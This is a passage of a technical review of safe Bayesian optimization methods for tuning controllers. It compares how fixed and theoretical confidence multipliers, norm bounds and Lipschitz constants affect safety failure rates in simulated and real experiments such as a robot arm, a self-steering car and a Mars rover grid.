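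All these percentages are averages over functions drawn from the model, but an engineer has one machine with one fixed f. A function of norm 10 can equal 0.70 at the factory setting and −2.3 at a distance of 0.3. Such a drop has almost no chance of occurring under the GP model, but a guarantee for B = 10 has to cover it. With a multiplier of 2 and normal noise of standard deviation 0.1, the first reading is enough to certify the dangerous gain in about two runs out of three, so the failure rate on this machine is unrelated to the nominal 95%.

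The determinant formula from Abbasi-Yadkori's thesis leads to a similar conclusion. When λ equals the squared noise parameter R², the noise term alone is at least √(2 ln(1/δ)). Even with B = 0, meaning f is zero everywhere, a multiplier of 2 could not support a δ below 13.5%. The limit is 1.1% for a multiplier of 3 and 0.03% for a multiplier of 4. With B = 2, B alone equals a multiplier of 2, which leaves nothing for the noise term.

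### The values in use

Fiedler and colleagues list fixed values of 2, 3 and 4 from published experiments. Some of the papers write the multiplier as √β, so a quoted value may be β, the square of the multiplier.

Two of the later algorithms also protect the machine with a backup controller. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) extended SafeOpt so that it can cross a stretch of unsafe settings. It monitors the machine during a trial and switches to the backup controller, already known to be safe, when the machine nears a limit. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2023) adapted this idea to machines with more state variables, such as robot arms.

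| Experiment | Multiplier | Trials | Reported failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone with linear controller, Berkenkamp and colleagues | 2 | 30 flights | none |
| Simulated Mars rover, Turchetta and colleagues | 1.41 | 525 rounds | none |
| Real pendulum, Baumann and colleagues | 3 or 1.73 | several runs | none |
| Simulated arm reaching for a point, Sukhija and colleagues | 4 | 20 runs of 200 | about 0.1% of trials |
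| Simulated arm following a path, Sukhija and colleagues | 3 | 20 runs of 200 | none |
| Real arm following a path near a wall, Sukhija and colleagues | 3 | 3 runs of 50 | none |

Fiedler and colleagues also list a multiplier of 3 for 2019 work by Helwa and others. The pendulum entry is ambiguous because Baumann and colleagues set β to 3 but write the interval with √β. The multiplier is probably 3 rather than √3, because they built on the original SafeOpt code, which scales the interval by β itself. The multiplier of 4 that Fiedler and colleagues list for the robot-arm work applies to only one of its simulations.

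That simulation used the largest multiplier in the table and was the only one with reported failures. Its failure rate was 0.1% over 4,000 trials, or about four unsafe trials. The failures all happened in the stage that works like ordinary SafeOpt, so the riskier search outside the safe set did not cause them. Sukhija and colleagues say that a larger β could have prevented them but would have changed how fast the algorithm converged.

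The multiplier alone is also a poor measure of how cautious an experiment was. If the user multiplies both the prior variance and the noise variance by four, the predictions stay the same but every posterior standard deviation doubles, so a multiplier of 2 has the effect of 4. In the pendulum experiment, the prior standard deviation was about 2.2, although the safety margin, an angle in radians, could never exceed 1.57. The length scale was 0.01 for gains between 0 and 1. Both choices made the search more cautious than one would expect from a multiplier of 3, and they may have contributed as much as the multiplier to the absence of safety violations.

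### The software defaults

The researchers behind the drone experiments released their code as a Python package, safeopt. Its main class takes a GP, a list of candidate settings and a safety threshold. According to the SafeOpt documentation, the Lipschitz constant is optional. If the user leaves it out, the program uses the GP's confidence intervals directly. The multiplier can be a constant or a function of the time step, and defaults to 2.

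The SafeOpt package page for version 0.14 shows a default of 3 instead. It also describes the opposite behavior for the Lipschitz option, with the program using the GP's intervals when the user enters a constant.

The class has no input for B, R or δ, so a user who wants a theoretical multiplier must calculate it separately and pass it in as a function. With the defaults, the search uses no Lipschitz constant and has no stated failure probability.

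### Where benchmarks got L

Researchers who kept the Lipschitz constant L in their simulations could compute it from the test function, which an engineer working on a real system cannot do. In *Are Evolutionary Algorithms Safe Optimizers?*, Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2022) compared SafeOpt and its variants with evolutionary algorithms, which improve a population of candidate settings by selection and random change. They used a multiplier of 2 and set L to the steepest gradient of the test function on a grid, though they called knowing L a strong assumption in practice. Fiedler and colleagues likewise computed the derivative of their test function on a fine grid, took the largest value and added 10%.

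This is a reasonable choice for testing the multiplier, because a wrong L cannot then cause a failure. But it gives the algorithm information about the function it is supposed to learn.

A correct L can also make SafeOpt look slower than it needs to be, because L must cover the steepest slope in the whole domain, even where that slope has no influence on safety. One of the test functions of Kim and colleagues is f(x) = −‖x‖² on a square from −5 to 5, with the threshold set so that only the top 5% of the square is safe. The safe region is a disc of radius 1.26, inside which the slope never exceeds 2.5. The steepest slope on the whole square is 14.1, at the corners, far outside the safe region. If the algorithm knew the value at the peak exactly, it could certify points within 0.11 of the peak as safe using L = 14.1, compared with 0.63 using L = 2.5.

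### Does the record justify the practice?

The strongest argument for a fixed multiplier is the number of failures without one. On the same pendulum, Baumann and colleagues ran a common method that discourages constraint violations but does not forbid them. The method found a similarly good controller in fewer trials, but failed 10 times in one run and 7 times in another. In the path-following simulation of Sukhija and colleagues, it averaged more than 15 unsafe trials per run, while theirs had none. Sukhija and colleagues also cite applications of safe Bayesian optimization to a racing car, room heating and deep brain stimulation. Fiedler and colleagues accept that a fixed β can be a useful heuristic in practice.

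A fixed multiplier clearly reduces failures, but the experiments included far too few runs to show that it reduces the failure probability to a chosen δ. This is because δ applies to a whole run, so a run of 30 successful flights counts as one success. The real arm completed three runs without a failure, which is compatible at the 95% confidence level with a failure probability of up to 63% per run. For the 20 runs of the path-following simulation, the limit is 14%. Showing that the probability is below 1% would take 299 runs without a failure, all on similar machines.

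The engineer also has to choose the multiplier β, and Fiedler and colleagues stress that a hard constraint leaves no phase for tuning it. An engineer who starts with a small value learns that it is too small when the machine breaks. One who starts with a large value and lowers it until the search makes progress also gets no warning before the first failure. Finding the limit by trial and error therefore causes the failures that the method was supposed to prevent. The value found this way may also be too small for the next machine, whose constraint can be steeper.

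Sukhija and colleagues write that β has to suit the task and the "appetite for unsafe evaluations". Choosing β this way makes sense for an engineer who can accept a few broken parts, but methods with an explicit budget of failures are designed for that case.

Sukhija and colleagues avoided part of the problem by using a simulator to find a range for β and the kernel settings. They then fixed β and adjusted the other settings in cautious experiments on the real arm. Simulation can show that a multiplier is too small without breaking a real arm, but the choice then depends on the simulator's accuracy. If the real safety margin falls more steeply than the simulated one, the engineer may not find out until the arm collides with the wall.

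## Testing the fixed multiplier, 2021 to 2024

Checking a failure probability takes hundreds of runs on identical machines, which only a simulation can provide. It can repeat a run 10,000 times on a function whose norm, slope and noise the researchers know exactly. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe tested confidence bounds this way in 2021 and believed they were the first to do so. In their 2024 paper on safety, Fiedler and colleagues used this method to test the common multiplier of 2 and SafeOpt itself. With that multiplier, SafeOpt tried an unsafe setting in about 4% of runs on average and 29% on the worst function. With the theoretical multiplier, it tried none, but about 30% of the runs never got started.

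### How often the bound fails

Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions on the interval from 0 to 1, each with a norm of exactly 10 under a squared exponential kernel with a length scale of 0.14. For each function they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 measurements at random settings, with normal noise of standard deviation 0.1. They fitted a Gaussian process (GP) with the correct kernel and noise variance to each data set. Then they checked whether the function stayed within two posterior standard deviations of the prediction at every point on a fine grid.

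On average, a function left this bound somewhere in 2,727 of its 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882.

The average alone is not very surprising, because the 95% rule applies to a single setting and the test covered all of them. If the interval contained ten stretches with independent errors, even functions drawn at random from the GP would go outside the bound somewhere in the interval about 37% of the time.

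The standard deviation shows that the bound failed much more often for some functions than for others. If it had failed with the same probability of 27% for every function, the counts would have differed only by chance, with a standard deviation of about 45. The actual standard deviation is close to the largest possible for counts between 0 and 10,000 with this average, which is 4,450. For example, 67 functions that never left the bound and 33 that left it in 83% of their data sets would give almost exactly the reported numbers. Whatever the true distribution was, at least one function left its bound in more than 8,000 data sets, and more than half of the functions left theirs less often than average.

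An engineer with one machine therefore learns little from the 27% figure. A multiplier of 2 may be adequate for that machine, or it may give a wrong bound almost every time, and the engineer cannot tell which before the first experiment.

The preprint and the journal version of the paper report the same counts but describe the test differently. In the preprint, Fiedler and colleagues define the functions on the interval from −2 to 2 but take measurements only between 0 and 1, which would leave three quarters of the interval without data. The journal version gives 0 to 1 for both.

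### From a wrong bound to an unsafe experiment

A wrong bound can lead to an unsafe experiment only if it is a lower bound that is too high near the safety threshold. No harm follows if the function rises above its upper bound, or if it drops below its lower bound but stays well above the threshold. SafeOpt keeps the highest lower bound it has computed for each setting, so a single overestimate is permanent.

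To measure the actual risk, Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt on functions of the same type. They set the threshold slightly below each function's average value, so that part of the interval was unsafe. They then selected a function with many violations and ran SafeOpt on it 10,000 times with a multiplier of 2. In 2,862 of these runs, SafeOpt tried at least one unsafe setting. The kernel, the noise variance and the Lipschitz constant L were all correct, so the violations were due to the multiplier.

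Selecting a bad function is a fair way to test a guarantee that has to hold for every function within the norm bound, though the resulting 29% is not a typical failure rate. With 10,000 runs, the margin of error is only about 0.9 percentage points, so the selection can't have produced the result by luck.

The real robot arm completed three runs. On a machine that behaved like the selected function, a series of three runs would be entirely safe 36% of the time.

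### SafeOpt with a theoretical multiplier

Fiedler and colleagues then replaced the 2 with the determinant formula from Abbasi-Yadkori's thesis and called the result Real-β-SafeOpt. The rest of the algorithm, including its use of L, is the same as in the original SafeOpt. They claim no new theory, since both parts already existed, but they knew of no earlier test of the combination. The determinant can be slow to compute for large data sets, which hardly matters when every measurement is an experiment on a real machine.

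With δ = 0.01 and the true norm of 10, Real-β-SafeOpt had no violations in 10,000 runs on the selected function. At 95% confidence, its failure probability there is below 0.03%, far less than the 1% the user allowed.

With B = 2.5, a quarter of the true norm, the same algorithm broke the constraint in 1,338 runs, more than 13 times the allowed rate. The formula was still correct, but the value of B used in it was too small. Fiedler and colleagues did not test values between 2.5 and 10, so it is unclear how large an error in B the method can tolerate.

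### Results for all 100 functions

The next table gives the results for 100 functions with 10,000 runs each. It includes LoSBO, which Fiedler and colleagues introduced in the same paper. LoSBO uses L and a hard limit on the noise to certify settings as safe, and uses the GP only to choose among them.

| Method | Runs with a violation | Same, worst function | Runs that never started | Final performance |
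|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 0 | 0 | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0 | 0 | 0.018% | 90.90% |

A run apparently counts as never started if the algorithm could not certify any setting beyond its starting points. Final performance measures the setting the algorithm considers best at the end, on a scale from 0% at the safety threshold to 100% at the function's true maximum.

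In the row for B = 2.5, the average violation rate is 0.859%, below the allowed 1%, but the rate on the worst function is 13.38%. A test that reported only averages would have passed B = 2.5.

The paper does not make clear which noise was used for the table. It describes normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 for the selected function, and uniform noise between −0.01 and 0.01 for the comparisons between algorithms. The table seems to belong to the comparisons, but its figures for the worst function are identical to those for the selected function.

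For B = 2.5, the determinant formula gives a multiplier of at least 6.2 with the normal noise and between 2.9 and 3.5 with the uniform noise. In both cases, raising a fixed multiplier from 2 to 3, as some experimenters did, would probably still have produced violations on this function in more than a tenth of runs.

### What a correct norm bound costs

A wide confidence bound can stop a run at the start, because SafeOpt certifies new settings only from a lower bound well above the threshold. After one reading at the starting point, the half-width there is 0.2 with a multiplier of 2. With uniform and normal noise respectively, it is 1.0 and 1.4 for B = 10, and 2.0 and 2.4 for B = 20. A starting point 0.8 above the threshold is therefore high enough with the multiplier of 2, but not yet with B = 10 or B = 20. Repeated readings narrow the bound, but each uses one of the run's 20 measurements.

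The loss in final performance looks small by comparison, at about six percentage points when the correct norm bound replaces a multiplier of 2. However, Fiedler and colleagues chose each starting point at random from the safe stretch around the function's maximum, so many runs began at a good setting. If the performance figure for B = 20 covers all runs, those that never started must have averaged at least 66%. The engineers who tuned the drone began with a poor controller, and a run that never started would have left them with it.

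B = 10 is also the best case for the theoretical multiplier, because it equals the true norm. A user who does not know the norm has to guess high, and guessing twice the true value prevented 68% of runs from starting. Tokmak and colleagues also warn that too large a value can end exploration early.

Users also have no good way to judge which guesses are high. Fiedler and colleagues review the known formulas for the RKHS norm. For many common kernels, the norm is a kind of energy that weights rapid variation heavily, which helps intuition but doesn't give an engineer a number. Numerical methods based on the general formulas usually give only lower bounds on the norm, and they require exact function values. In a 2025 summary for control engineers, Fiedler and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently ensure the safety of SafeOpt-type algorithms in practice as long as it depends on an upper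 bound on the norm.

Part of the loss in performance may come from the choice of the nominal noise variance λ. In the comparisons with uniform noise, Fiedler and colleagues set λ to 0.01, the same number as R, although the actual variance of this noise is about 0.00003. With λ = R² = 0.0001, the half-width after one reading would be 0.14 for B = 10 instead of 1.0. If the table is based on the uniform noise, many of the runs that never started might have started with this smaller λ, without any loss of safety.

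The same calculation helps explain LoSBO's result. Fiedler and colleagues set its error allowance to 0.02 per reading, twice the largest possible error, so its lower bound at a measured point was far tighter from the first reading on. LoSBO also did better than Real-β-SafeOpt on functions from a Matérn kernel, where a version that searches without a grid did nearly as well as LoSBO.

### Why the paper rejects a comparison with tuned multipliers

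Fiedler and colleagues consider it impossible to meaningfully compare SafeOpt with a well-chosen fixed multiplier to Real-β-SafeOpt, whatever the table might seem to suggest, because the two methods solve different problems. If an engineer finds the multiplier by trial and error, the trials are part of the method, and some may be unsafe. If the engineer picks a value from habit or from earlier projects, nothing connects it to the function being optimized. Fiedler and colleagues call this a form of cautious optimization, which makes accidents less likely but does not guarantee a limit on their probability.

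This argument applies to users who cannot accept any failure. For others, a comparison could count accidents both during and after tuning, but the paper contains no such experiment. The β = 2 in its table was taken from the literature without tuning. An engineer who can accept an accident in about 4% of runs may still prefer this value, though the rate for a particular machine could be several times higher.

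### A wrong length scale

Even the correct norm does not guarantee safety if the length scale is wrong. Fiedler and colleagues generated functions from a Matérn kernel with smoothness parameter 3/2 and gave the GP a length scale four times too long. Real-β-SafeOpt then violated the constraint, although δ was 0.01 and B was the true norm under the original kernel.

The journal version reports violations in 12.57% of all runs, but in only 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) on the worst function. These rates contradict each other, because an average cannot be higher than the worst case. The preprint contains the same two figures. Whichever figure is right, violations on the worst function occurred at least nine times as often as δ allows.

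The failures occurred because a function's norm depends on the kernel. On the whole real line, a single Matérn bump with norm 10 has a norm of about 30 under a kernel with four times the length scale. For functions that vary very rapidly, the norm can grow almost eightfold. B = 10 was therefore too low a norm bound for the kernel the GP was using.

As a remedy, Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe had proposed a wider bound in 2021 that allows for a limited difference between the true kernel and the one in use. When they repeated their length-scale test with this bound, no function left it in any data set. But its average width was about 95, while the functions apparently had a norm of 2 and so could never leave the range from −2 to 2. The bound was therefore too wide to help decide which settings are safe.

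In the 2024 tests, a length scale five times too short mainly made the search less effective. In another test, Fiedler and colleagues generated functions from the Matérn kernel but used a squared exponential kernel with the same length scale in the GP. The search performed about as well as with the correct kernel. They suspect that the length scale matters more than the type of kernel, but they give no violation rate for this test. The theorem does not cover this test because sums of Matérn bumps lie outside the squared exponential kernel's function space. Every function in that space is infinitely differentiable, but the second derivative of a Matérn bump has a kink at the bump's centre.

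### How far the results apply

All the SafeOpt runs used synthetic functions of one variable, which makes it possible to check every setting. But a controller often has several gains, and the failure rates could be higher or lower with more variables. Most of the tests with the squared exponential kernel used functions built from an orthonormal basis, the kind that had caused the violations in 2021. Real-β-SafeOpt performed slightly better on functions built as sums of kernel bumps.

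The researchers also chose the norm, which was 10. A multiplier of 2 would probably have looked much safer on functions of norm 1 and much less safe on functions of norm 50. A norm of 10 is not obviously extreme, since the earlier estimate for the drone was at least about 20. But nobody knows the norms of real machines, so we can't use the 4% to estimate how often SafeOpt fails in practice.

Finally, every run used an almost exact L, computed from the test function. A value that was too low could cause further violations, including in LoSBO, whose safety depends entirely on L. Fiedler and colleagues did not test the version without L that the drone experiments used, so they did not measure its failure rate with a multiplier of 2.

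## Safety from a known slope bound alone, 2023 to 2026

LoSBO had no violations in those tests, and almost every run got started. Because it certifies settings without the Gaussian process (GP), it needs neither a norm bound B nor a valid multiplier β. A second group of methods averages nearby measurements and relies on the Lipschitz constant L and an assumption of sub-Gaussian noise. The safety of both approaches depends on the user's value of L, and researchers disagree about whether L is easier to know than B.

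### The LoSBO rule and its proof

Fiedler and colleagues assume that L is known and that no measurement is off by more than a known amount E. After a measurement yᵢ at the setting xᵢ, LoSBO adds to the safe set every setting x for which

yᵢ − E − L·d(xᵢ, x) ≥ h.

This applies the lower cone of Milanese and Novara to one reading at a time. With y = 0.6, E = 0.1, L = 2 and h = 0, the certified radius is (0.6 − 0.1)/2 = 0.25.

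The proof is short. A reading is at most E too high, so f(xᵢ) ≥ yᵢ − E. Between xᵢ and x the function falls by at most L·d(xᵢ, x), and so

f(x) ≥ f(xᵢ) − L·d(xᵢ, x) ≥ yᵢ − E − L·d(xᵢ, x) ≥ h.

As in SafeOpt's proof, it follows by induction that every setting LoSBO tries is safe. Because the argument involves no probability, the guarantee holds with certainty if L and E are correct, and the user does not have to choose a failure probability δ.

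The proof uses only one side of each assumption: a limit on how far a reading can be too high and a limit on how fast f can fall. Fiedler and colleagues note that E may also differ between settings and change over time. Any known limit on how far f can fall over a given distance can replace the straight cone.

LoSBO's safety proof does not use the multiplier β. The algorithm still fits a GP and uses μ ± β·σ to find potential maximizers and expanders, but only to decide which certified setting to measure next. If β is too small, LoSBO may neglect a region too early. If β is too large, it may waste measurements on poor settings. Neither mistake can add an unsafe setting to the safe set. The user can therefore change β or refit the kernel's length scale during a run, which could invalidate the safety guarantee in SafeOpt. Fiedler and colleagues used β = 2 in their tests and suspect that this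 overly optimistic value helped LoSBO find good settings.

LoSBO can certify more than a GP bound mainly because L can limit the slope more tightly than B does. In the robot arm example, B = 10 allowed slopes of up to 10, and 20 measurements certified a distance of only 0.044. If the engineer knew only that limit and entered L = 10, LoSBO would certify a radius of 0.05 from a reading of 0.6, which is about the same. The larger radius of 0.25 comes from knowing that the slope never exceeds 2. LoSBO was given similar information in the published comparison.

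The LoSBO safe set is a union of balls around the measured settings, so a computer can search it without a grid. LoS-GP-UCB, a variant from the same paper, uses gradients to search each ball for the highest upper confidence bound. Fiedler and colleagues ran it on test functions with two, six and ten variables, where a fine grid would be impractical. They compared it only with random sampling on these functions.

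### What LoSBO gives up

As with the cone bounds, only the highest of several readings at one setting affects the safe set, so the noise does not average out. If the errors are usually about 0.01 but can reach 0.1, E must be 0.1. After 100 readings, the highest will typically be about 0.025 above the true value, so the lower bound will still be about 0.075 below it. The average of the same readings would be accurate to a few thousandths.

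LoSBO also loses SafeOpt's guarantee of reaching the best safely reachable setting. The proof of that guarantee relies on SafeOpt using the same GP interval to choose measurements and to certify settings, so when the interval at a point is narrow, the algorithm has certified nearly everything it can from that point. In LoSBO, the interval can become narrow before this has happened. Suppose f is 0.15 at the edge of the safe set, E is 0.1, and the first reading there is 0.06. The reading certifies nothing new. Measurements at neighbouring settings may then narrow the GP interval around 0.15, so LoSBO does not return, although a second reading might well have extended the safe set. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that such failures exist but did not see any in their experiments. They argue that the user can respond to poor exploration by adjusting β.

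Normal noise is excluded because it has no largest value. A user can still apply the rule to sub-Gaussian noise by accepting a small failure probability. For T readings, the choice

E = R · √(2 ln(T/δ))

keeps every reading from being more than E too high, with probability at least 1 − δ. With R = 0.1, 20 readings and δ = 0.01, this gives E = 0.39, and the certified radius in the example shrinks from 0.25 to 0.105.

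In their tests, Fiedler and colleagues set E to twice the true error limit, although the proof does not require this. They did so because a safe setting with f(x) just above h can still produce a reading below h, which an operator may mistake for a violation and answer with an emergency stop. With the doubled E, every newly certified setting lies above h by at least the error limit, so its readings cannot fall below h. However, LoSBO can no longer certify settings that are safe by a smaller margin.

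### Tuning a car's steering

Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025), in *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*, extended LoSBO to several constraints and used it on a real car, an Opel Astra that steered itself around a closed track. They tuned up to three gains of the steering controller. After each lap they measured how closely the car had followed its planned path, along with two safety margins:

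- The car must never be more than 2 metres off the path.
- On the longest straight, where the car drove at about 55 km/h, the software pretended that the car had suddenly moved 1 metre sideways. The car's turning rate afterwards must not exceed 0.2 radians per second.

The second constraint rules out controllers that take corners well but oscillate on a straight. The car could not stop after every lap, so the algorithm chose the next gains during a lap and certified them using only data from completed laps.

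Menn and colleagues rescaled each gain to run from 0 to 1. They estimated L for the simulations from a grid of points and their knowledge of the controller, and relied on expert knowledge and what they had learned in simulation for the car.

| Runs | L for distance from the path (metres) | L for turning rate (radians per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 10 | 3 |
| Car, one gain | 4 | 1.5 |
| Car, three gains | 10 | 1.5 |

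An engineer can judge whether such numbers are plausible. A value of 4 means that changing the gain by a tenth of its range changes the largest deviation from the path by at most 0.4 metres. But a grid of points can only show that L is at least a certain size, so the guarantee depends on the experts' judgement that the true slope is no steeper. The turning-rate value for the car was also half the one for the simulation, and the paper does not explain why. If a limit near 3 was necessary in simulation and the car behaved similarly, 1.5 was too low.

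The first experiment on the car tuned one gain and improved performance by 70% over the initial controller in 15 iterations. The second started from a safe set found in the first and tuned all three gains, improving performance by about a further 28% in 13 iterations. Neither experiment violated a constraint.

The slope limits probably kept the second search local. The margin for the turning rate cannot exceed 0.2. If Menn and colleagues used the same E = 0.1 as in simulation, an accurate reading could certify only gains within (0.2 − 0.1)/1.5 = 0.067 of those tested. Thirteen balls of that radius fill less than 2% of the space of three gains.

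During the car tests, a flaw in the communication protocol corrupted some of the measurements that the algorithm used. The tests remained safe, and Menn and colleagues, who recovered the correct values from the logs afterwards, describe the method as robust to these errors. The proof does not guarantee safety under such errors, because it assumes that every reading is within E of the truth. With L = 4, a one-metre error in the favourable direction enlarges the certified radius by a quarter of the gain's range.

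The simulations, with 100 runs per configuration, do not show a safety advantage either, because SafeOpt-MC, the version of SafeOpt for several constraints, also had no violations. The printed definition of the safe set also contains a mistake. It applies the latest reading around every setting in the previous safe set, which could certify unsafe gains. The proof covers only the setting where the car took the reading.

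### Averaging nearby measurements

A method can average measurements without a GP. The Nadaraya–Watson estimator, which dates from 1964, predicts f(x) by a weighted average of the measurements near x:

f̂(x) = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

Each weight wᵢ depends on the distance between xᵢ and x and is zero beyond a chosen distance b, the bandwidth. With a box kernel, every measurement within the bandwidth has weight 1, and the prediction is their plain average. (This kernel only sets the weights. The guarantee does not require f to lie in a function space defined by it, so the user needs no norm bound.)

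Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2024), in *A computationally lightweight safe learning algorithm*, introduced CoLSafe, a SafeOpt-type method that uses this estimator instead of a GP. As with a GP, the prediction error has two parts. The first is the difference between f(x) and the average of the true values at the measured points, which is at most L·b because the estimator only uses measurements taken within b of x. The second is the averaged noise, which they bound with the same kind of argument as in the GP proofs, but averaging over a single random number instead of random functions.

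SafeOpt's safety proof requires the bound at all settings and in all rounds at once, whereas their derivation establishes it for one setting in one round. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, closed this gap. For n measurements within the bandwidth and a box kernel, their half-width is

L·b + (R/n) · √(1 + n) · √(2 ln(2N√(1 + n)/δ)),

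where N is the number of states and R the sub-Gaussian parameter. The factor 2 in front of N is there because the bound covers both a reward and a safety function. Extending the guarantee to all states costs little, since N appears only inside a logarithm. The next table uses L = 1, b = 0.1, R = 0.1, 400 states and δ = 0.05.

| Measurements within the bandwidth | L·b | Noise term | Half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
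| 1 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.105 |

More data shrinks the noise term towards zero but leaves the first term at 0.10, which the formula includes even if all measurements were taken exactly at x. A smaller bandwidth reduces the first term but leaves fewer measurements to average. If 100 measurements are spread evenly over a disc of radius 0.1, only about 25 lie within 0.05 of its centre. Halving the bandwidth then lowers the first term to 0.05 but raises the noise term to 0.10, so the half-width stays at about 0.15.

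The algorithm uses the Lipschitz constant L a second time when it certifies neighbouring settings with the radius rule. Suppose the average of the 100 measurements is 0.60 and h = 0. With L = 1, the lower bound and the certified radius are both 0.45. With L = 2, the lower bound is 0.35 and the radius is 0.18. If the true constant is 2, a user who enters 1 therefore gets a radius about two and a half times the correct one.

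The main advantage of these methods is speed. Baumann and colleagues used CoLSafe and SafeOpt to tune two controller parameters on a simulated robot arm with seven joints. By the 410th and last trial, SafeOpt took more than an hour on a laptop to suggest the next setting, while CoLSafe took 12.5 seconds. They attribute the difference to SafeOpt's GP calculations, whose running time grows with the cube of the number of measurements. But a laptop can invert a 410-by-410 matrix in well under a second, so SafeOpt probably spent most of that hour on other steps, such as searching the grid for potential expanders.

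SafeOpt certified a larger region than CoLSafe in the same number of trials. CoLSafe used L = 1.75 and b = 0.5, so L·b alone was 0.875, and only settings with an estimated safety margin above that could extend the safe set. On real hardware, trials are usually more limited than computing time, which favours SafeOpt unless the robot has to do the calculations on a small onboard computer.

### A rover on Mars terrain

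Murali and colleagues built the algorithm CoLSafe-MDP for robots that have to travel between the places they measure. As in SafeMDP, the robot enters a place only if it is certified as safe, can be reached, and allows a safe return. The map is a grid, so the algorithm can store a few running sums for each cell. A new measurement changes only the sums of cells within the bandwidth, and the computation per update does not grow with the amount of data.

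The algorithm explores until the half-width is below a chosen target everywhere in the safe set, and then collects rewards. The target must be larger than L·b, because otherwise exploration might never end. The final policy is guaranteed to lose at most the equivalent of twice the target per step compared with the best policy in the safe region.

They tested it on a 40 by 40 grid of real terrain around a Martian crater, with randomly generated rewards. Cells with slopes above 29°, about a sixth of the grid, counted as unsafe. They compared it with SNO-MDP, a GP-based algorithm that also explores first and collects rewards afterwards.

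| | CoLSafe-MDP | SNO-MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Reported safe states | 1,979 | 674 |
| Violations | 0 | 1 |
| Mean reward of the final policy | 0.981 | 0.567 |
| Exploration time | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |
| Time collecting rewards | 35.04 s | 75.85 s |

The first row cannot be a count of distinct cells, because the grid has only 1,600 cells, about 1,330 of them safe. The claim that CoLSafe-MDP found nearly three times as many safe states is therefore unreliable. SNO-MDP also ran with a rule that stops exploration early once the best policy appears to lie inside the known safe set, so it was expected to certify fewer cells. It used a fixed confidence parameter of 4.1, so its single violation does not contradict the theory of GP bounds.

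The choice of L is a more basic problem. Murali and colleagues used L = 0.08 per cell, the same value as in an earlier test on randomly generated 20 by 20 grids. They measured safety by the tangent of the slope angle, so this value is valid only if the tangent never changes by more than 0.08 between neighbouring cells. They could have checked this on the height map, though a rover on unmapped ground could not, and they report no such check.

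The same constant limits exploration even with unlimited data. With a bandwidth of one cell, the rover must allow 0.08 for L·b and another 0.08 for the step to the next cell. Since tan 29° is 0.554, the rover can certify the neighbours of a cell whose slope it has estimated correctly only if the tangent of that slope is below 0.394, which corresponds to 21.5°. If L were twice as large, the limit would be about 13°.

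### Is L easier to know than B?

Fiedler and colleagues give three reasons for basing safety on L. It is a limit on a slope, which engineers can understand. It relates to what they already know, such as how sensitive a machine is to its settings. And it does not depend on the GP, so a wrong length scale, which invalidated B in Fiedler and colleagues' tests, cannot invalidate L. In their 2025 summary for control engineers, they write that L can come from physical knowledge or detailed simulations, and that practitioners have to judge it case by case. They know of no comparable way to obtain B in realistic cases. They concede that the exact L is rarely known either, and that a very cautious value slows exploration just as a cautious B does.

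Tokmak and colleagues reply that users of LoSBO usually know neither L nor the noise limit, and that estimating L is about as difficult as estimating the norm. Their own algorithm needs no separate L, because it limits how far f can fall by multiplying its estimate of B by the kernel distance. Baumann co-wrote that paper, but also both papers on averaging, which describe L as the more intuitive of the two constants.

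The two sides partly have different sources of knowledge in mind. If data are the only source, Tokmak and colleagues are right, because finite data give only a lower bound on either constant, even without noise.

L has a clear advantage if the engineer has other knowledge, but the advantage is smaller than the phrase "physical knowledge" suggests. Physics may limit how fast a motor turns or a room heats up. In controller tuning, however, f typically summarises a whole test run, for example as the largest deviation in a lap, and data sheets don't list how that changes with a gain. The values in the steering experiment came from simulation and expert judgement.

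The slope can also be steepest near the point where a controller becomes unstable, which is where it matters most. There, a small change in gain can turn a steady oscillation into a growing one, and an oscillation that grows by 20% per second is 38 times as large after 20 seconds. A coarse grid of simulations, or an expert who has only seen well-behaved controllers, may miss this steep region.

Even so, an expert can reject an absurd L but not an absurd B, so L is the better choice for a safety rule when someone understands the machine well enough to justify a value. The noise limit E must also be justified, which is easy for a sensor with known tolerances but much harder when test results also depend on wind, tyre wear or a faulty data link.

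Members of both groups have since written *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* together (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026). They agree that an upper bound on the norm cannot generally be derived from reasonable prior knowledge. They describe Lipschitz bounds as an alternative, but one that must be worked out separately for each application and gives up much of the theory available for kernel methods. Their proposed method estimates B for functions that the user can evaluate safely and without noise. Some simulations and control computations meet these conditions, but a first test run on an unknown machine does not.

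## Estimating the constants from data, 2017 to 2026

An engineer who cannot justify a value for L or B from knowledge of the machine can try to estimate it from test runs. Measurements alone give only lower bounds on both. Since 2017, researchers have developed estimators that handle noise and approach the true constant as data fill the domain. To get an upper bound from finitely many measurements, they had to make another assumption in place of a known constant. Few of these assumptions suit a search in which every test must be safe.

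### How noise inflates a slope

Suppose the arm's safety margin has a Lipschitz constant of L = 2 and no reading is off by more than E = 0.05. The engineer tests two gains 0.01 apart. The true margins differ by at most 0.02, but the readings can differ by 0.12, which gives a slope of 12. Noise accounts for 10 of that, and at a distance of 0.001 it could add 100. The largest observed slope can therefore grow without limit as the engineer adds readings closer together. Huang (2023), in *On the Theory of Lipschitz Continuous Machine Learning*, notes that many estimators based on Strongin's do not account for noise.

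The usual correction subtracts the largest difference that noise can cause, as in the consistency test of Milanese and Novara:

L̂ = maxᵢⱼ (|yᵢ − yⱼ| − 2E) / d(xᵢ, xⱼ).

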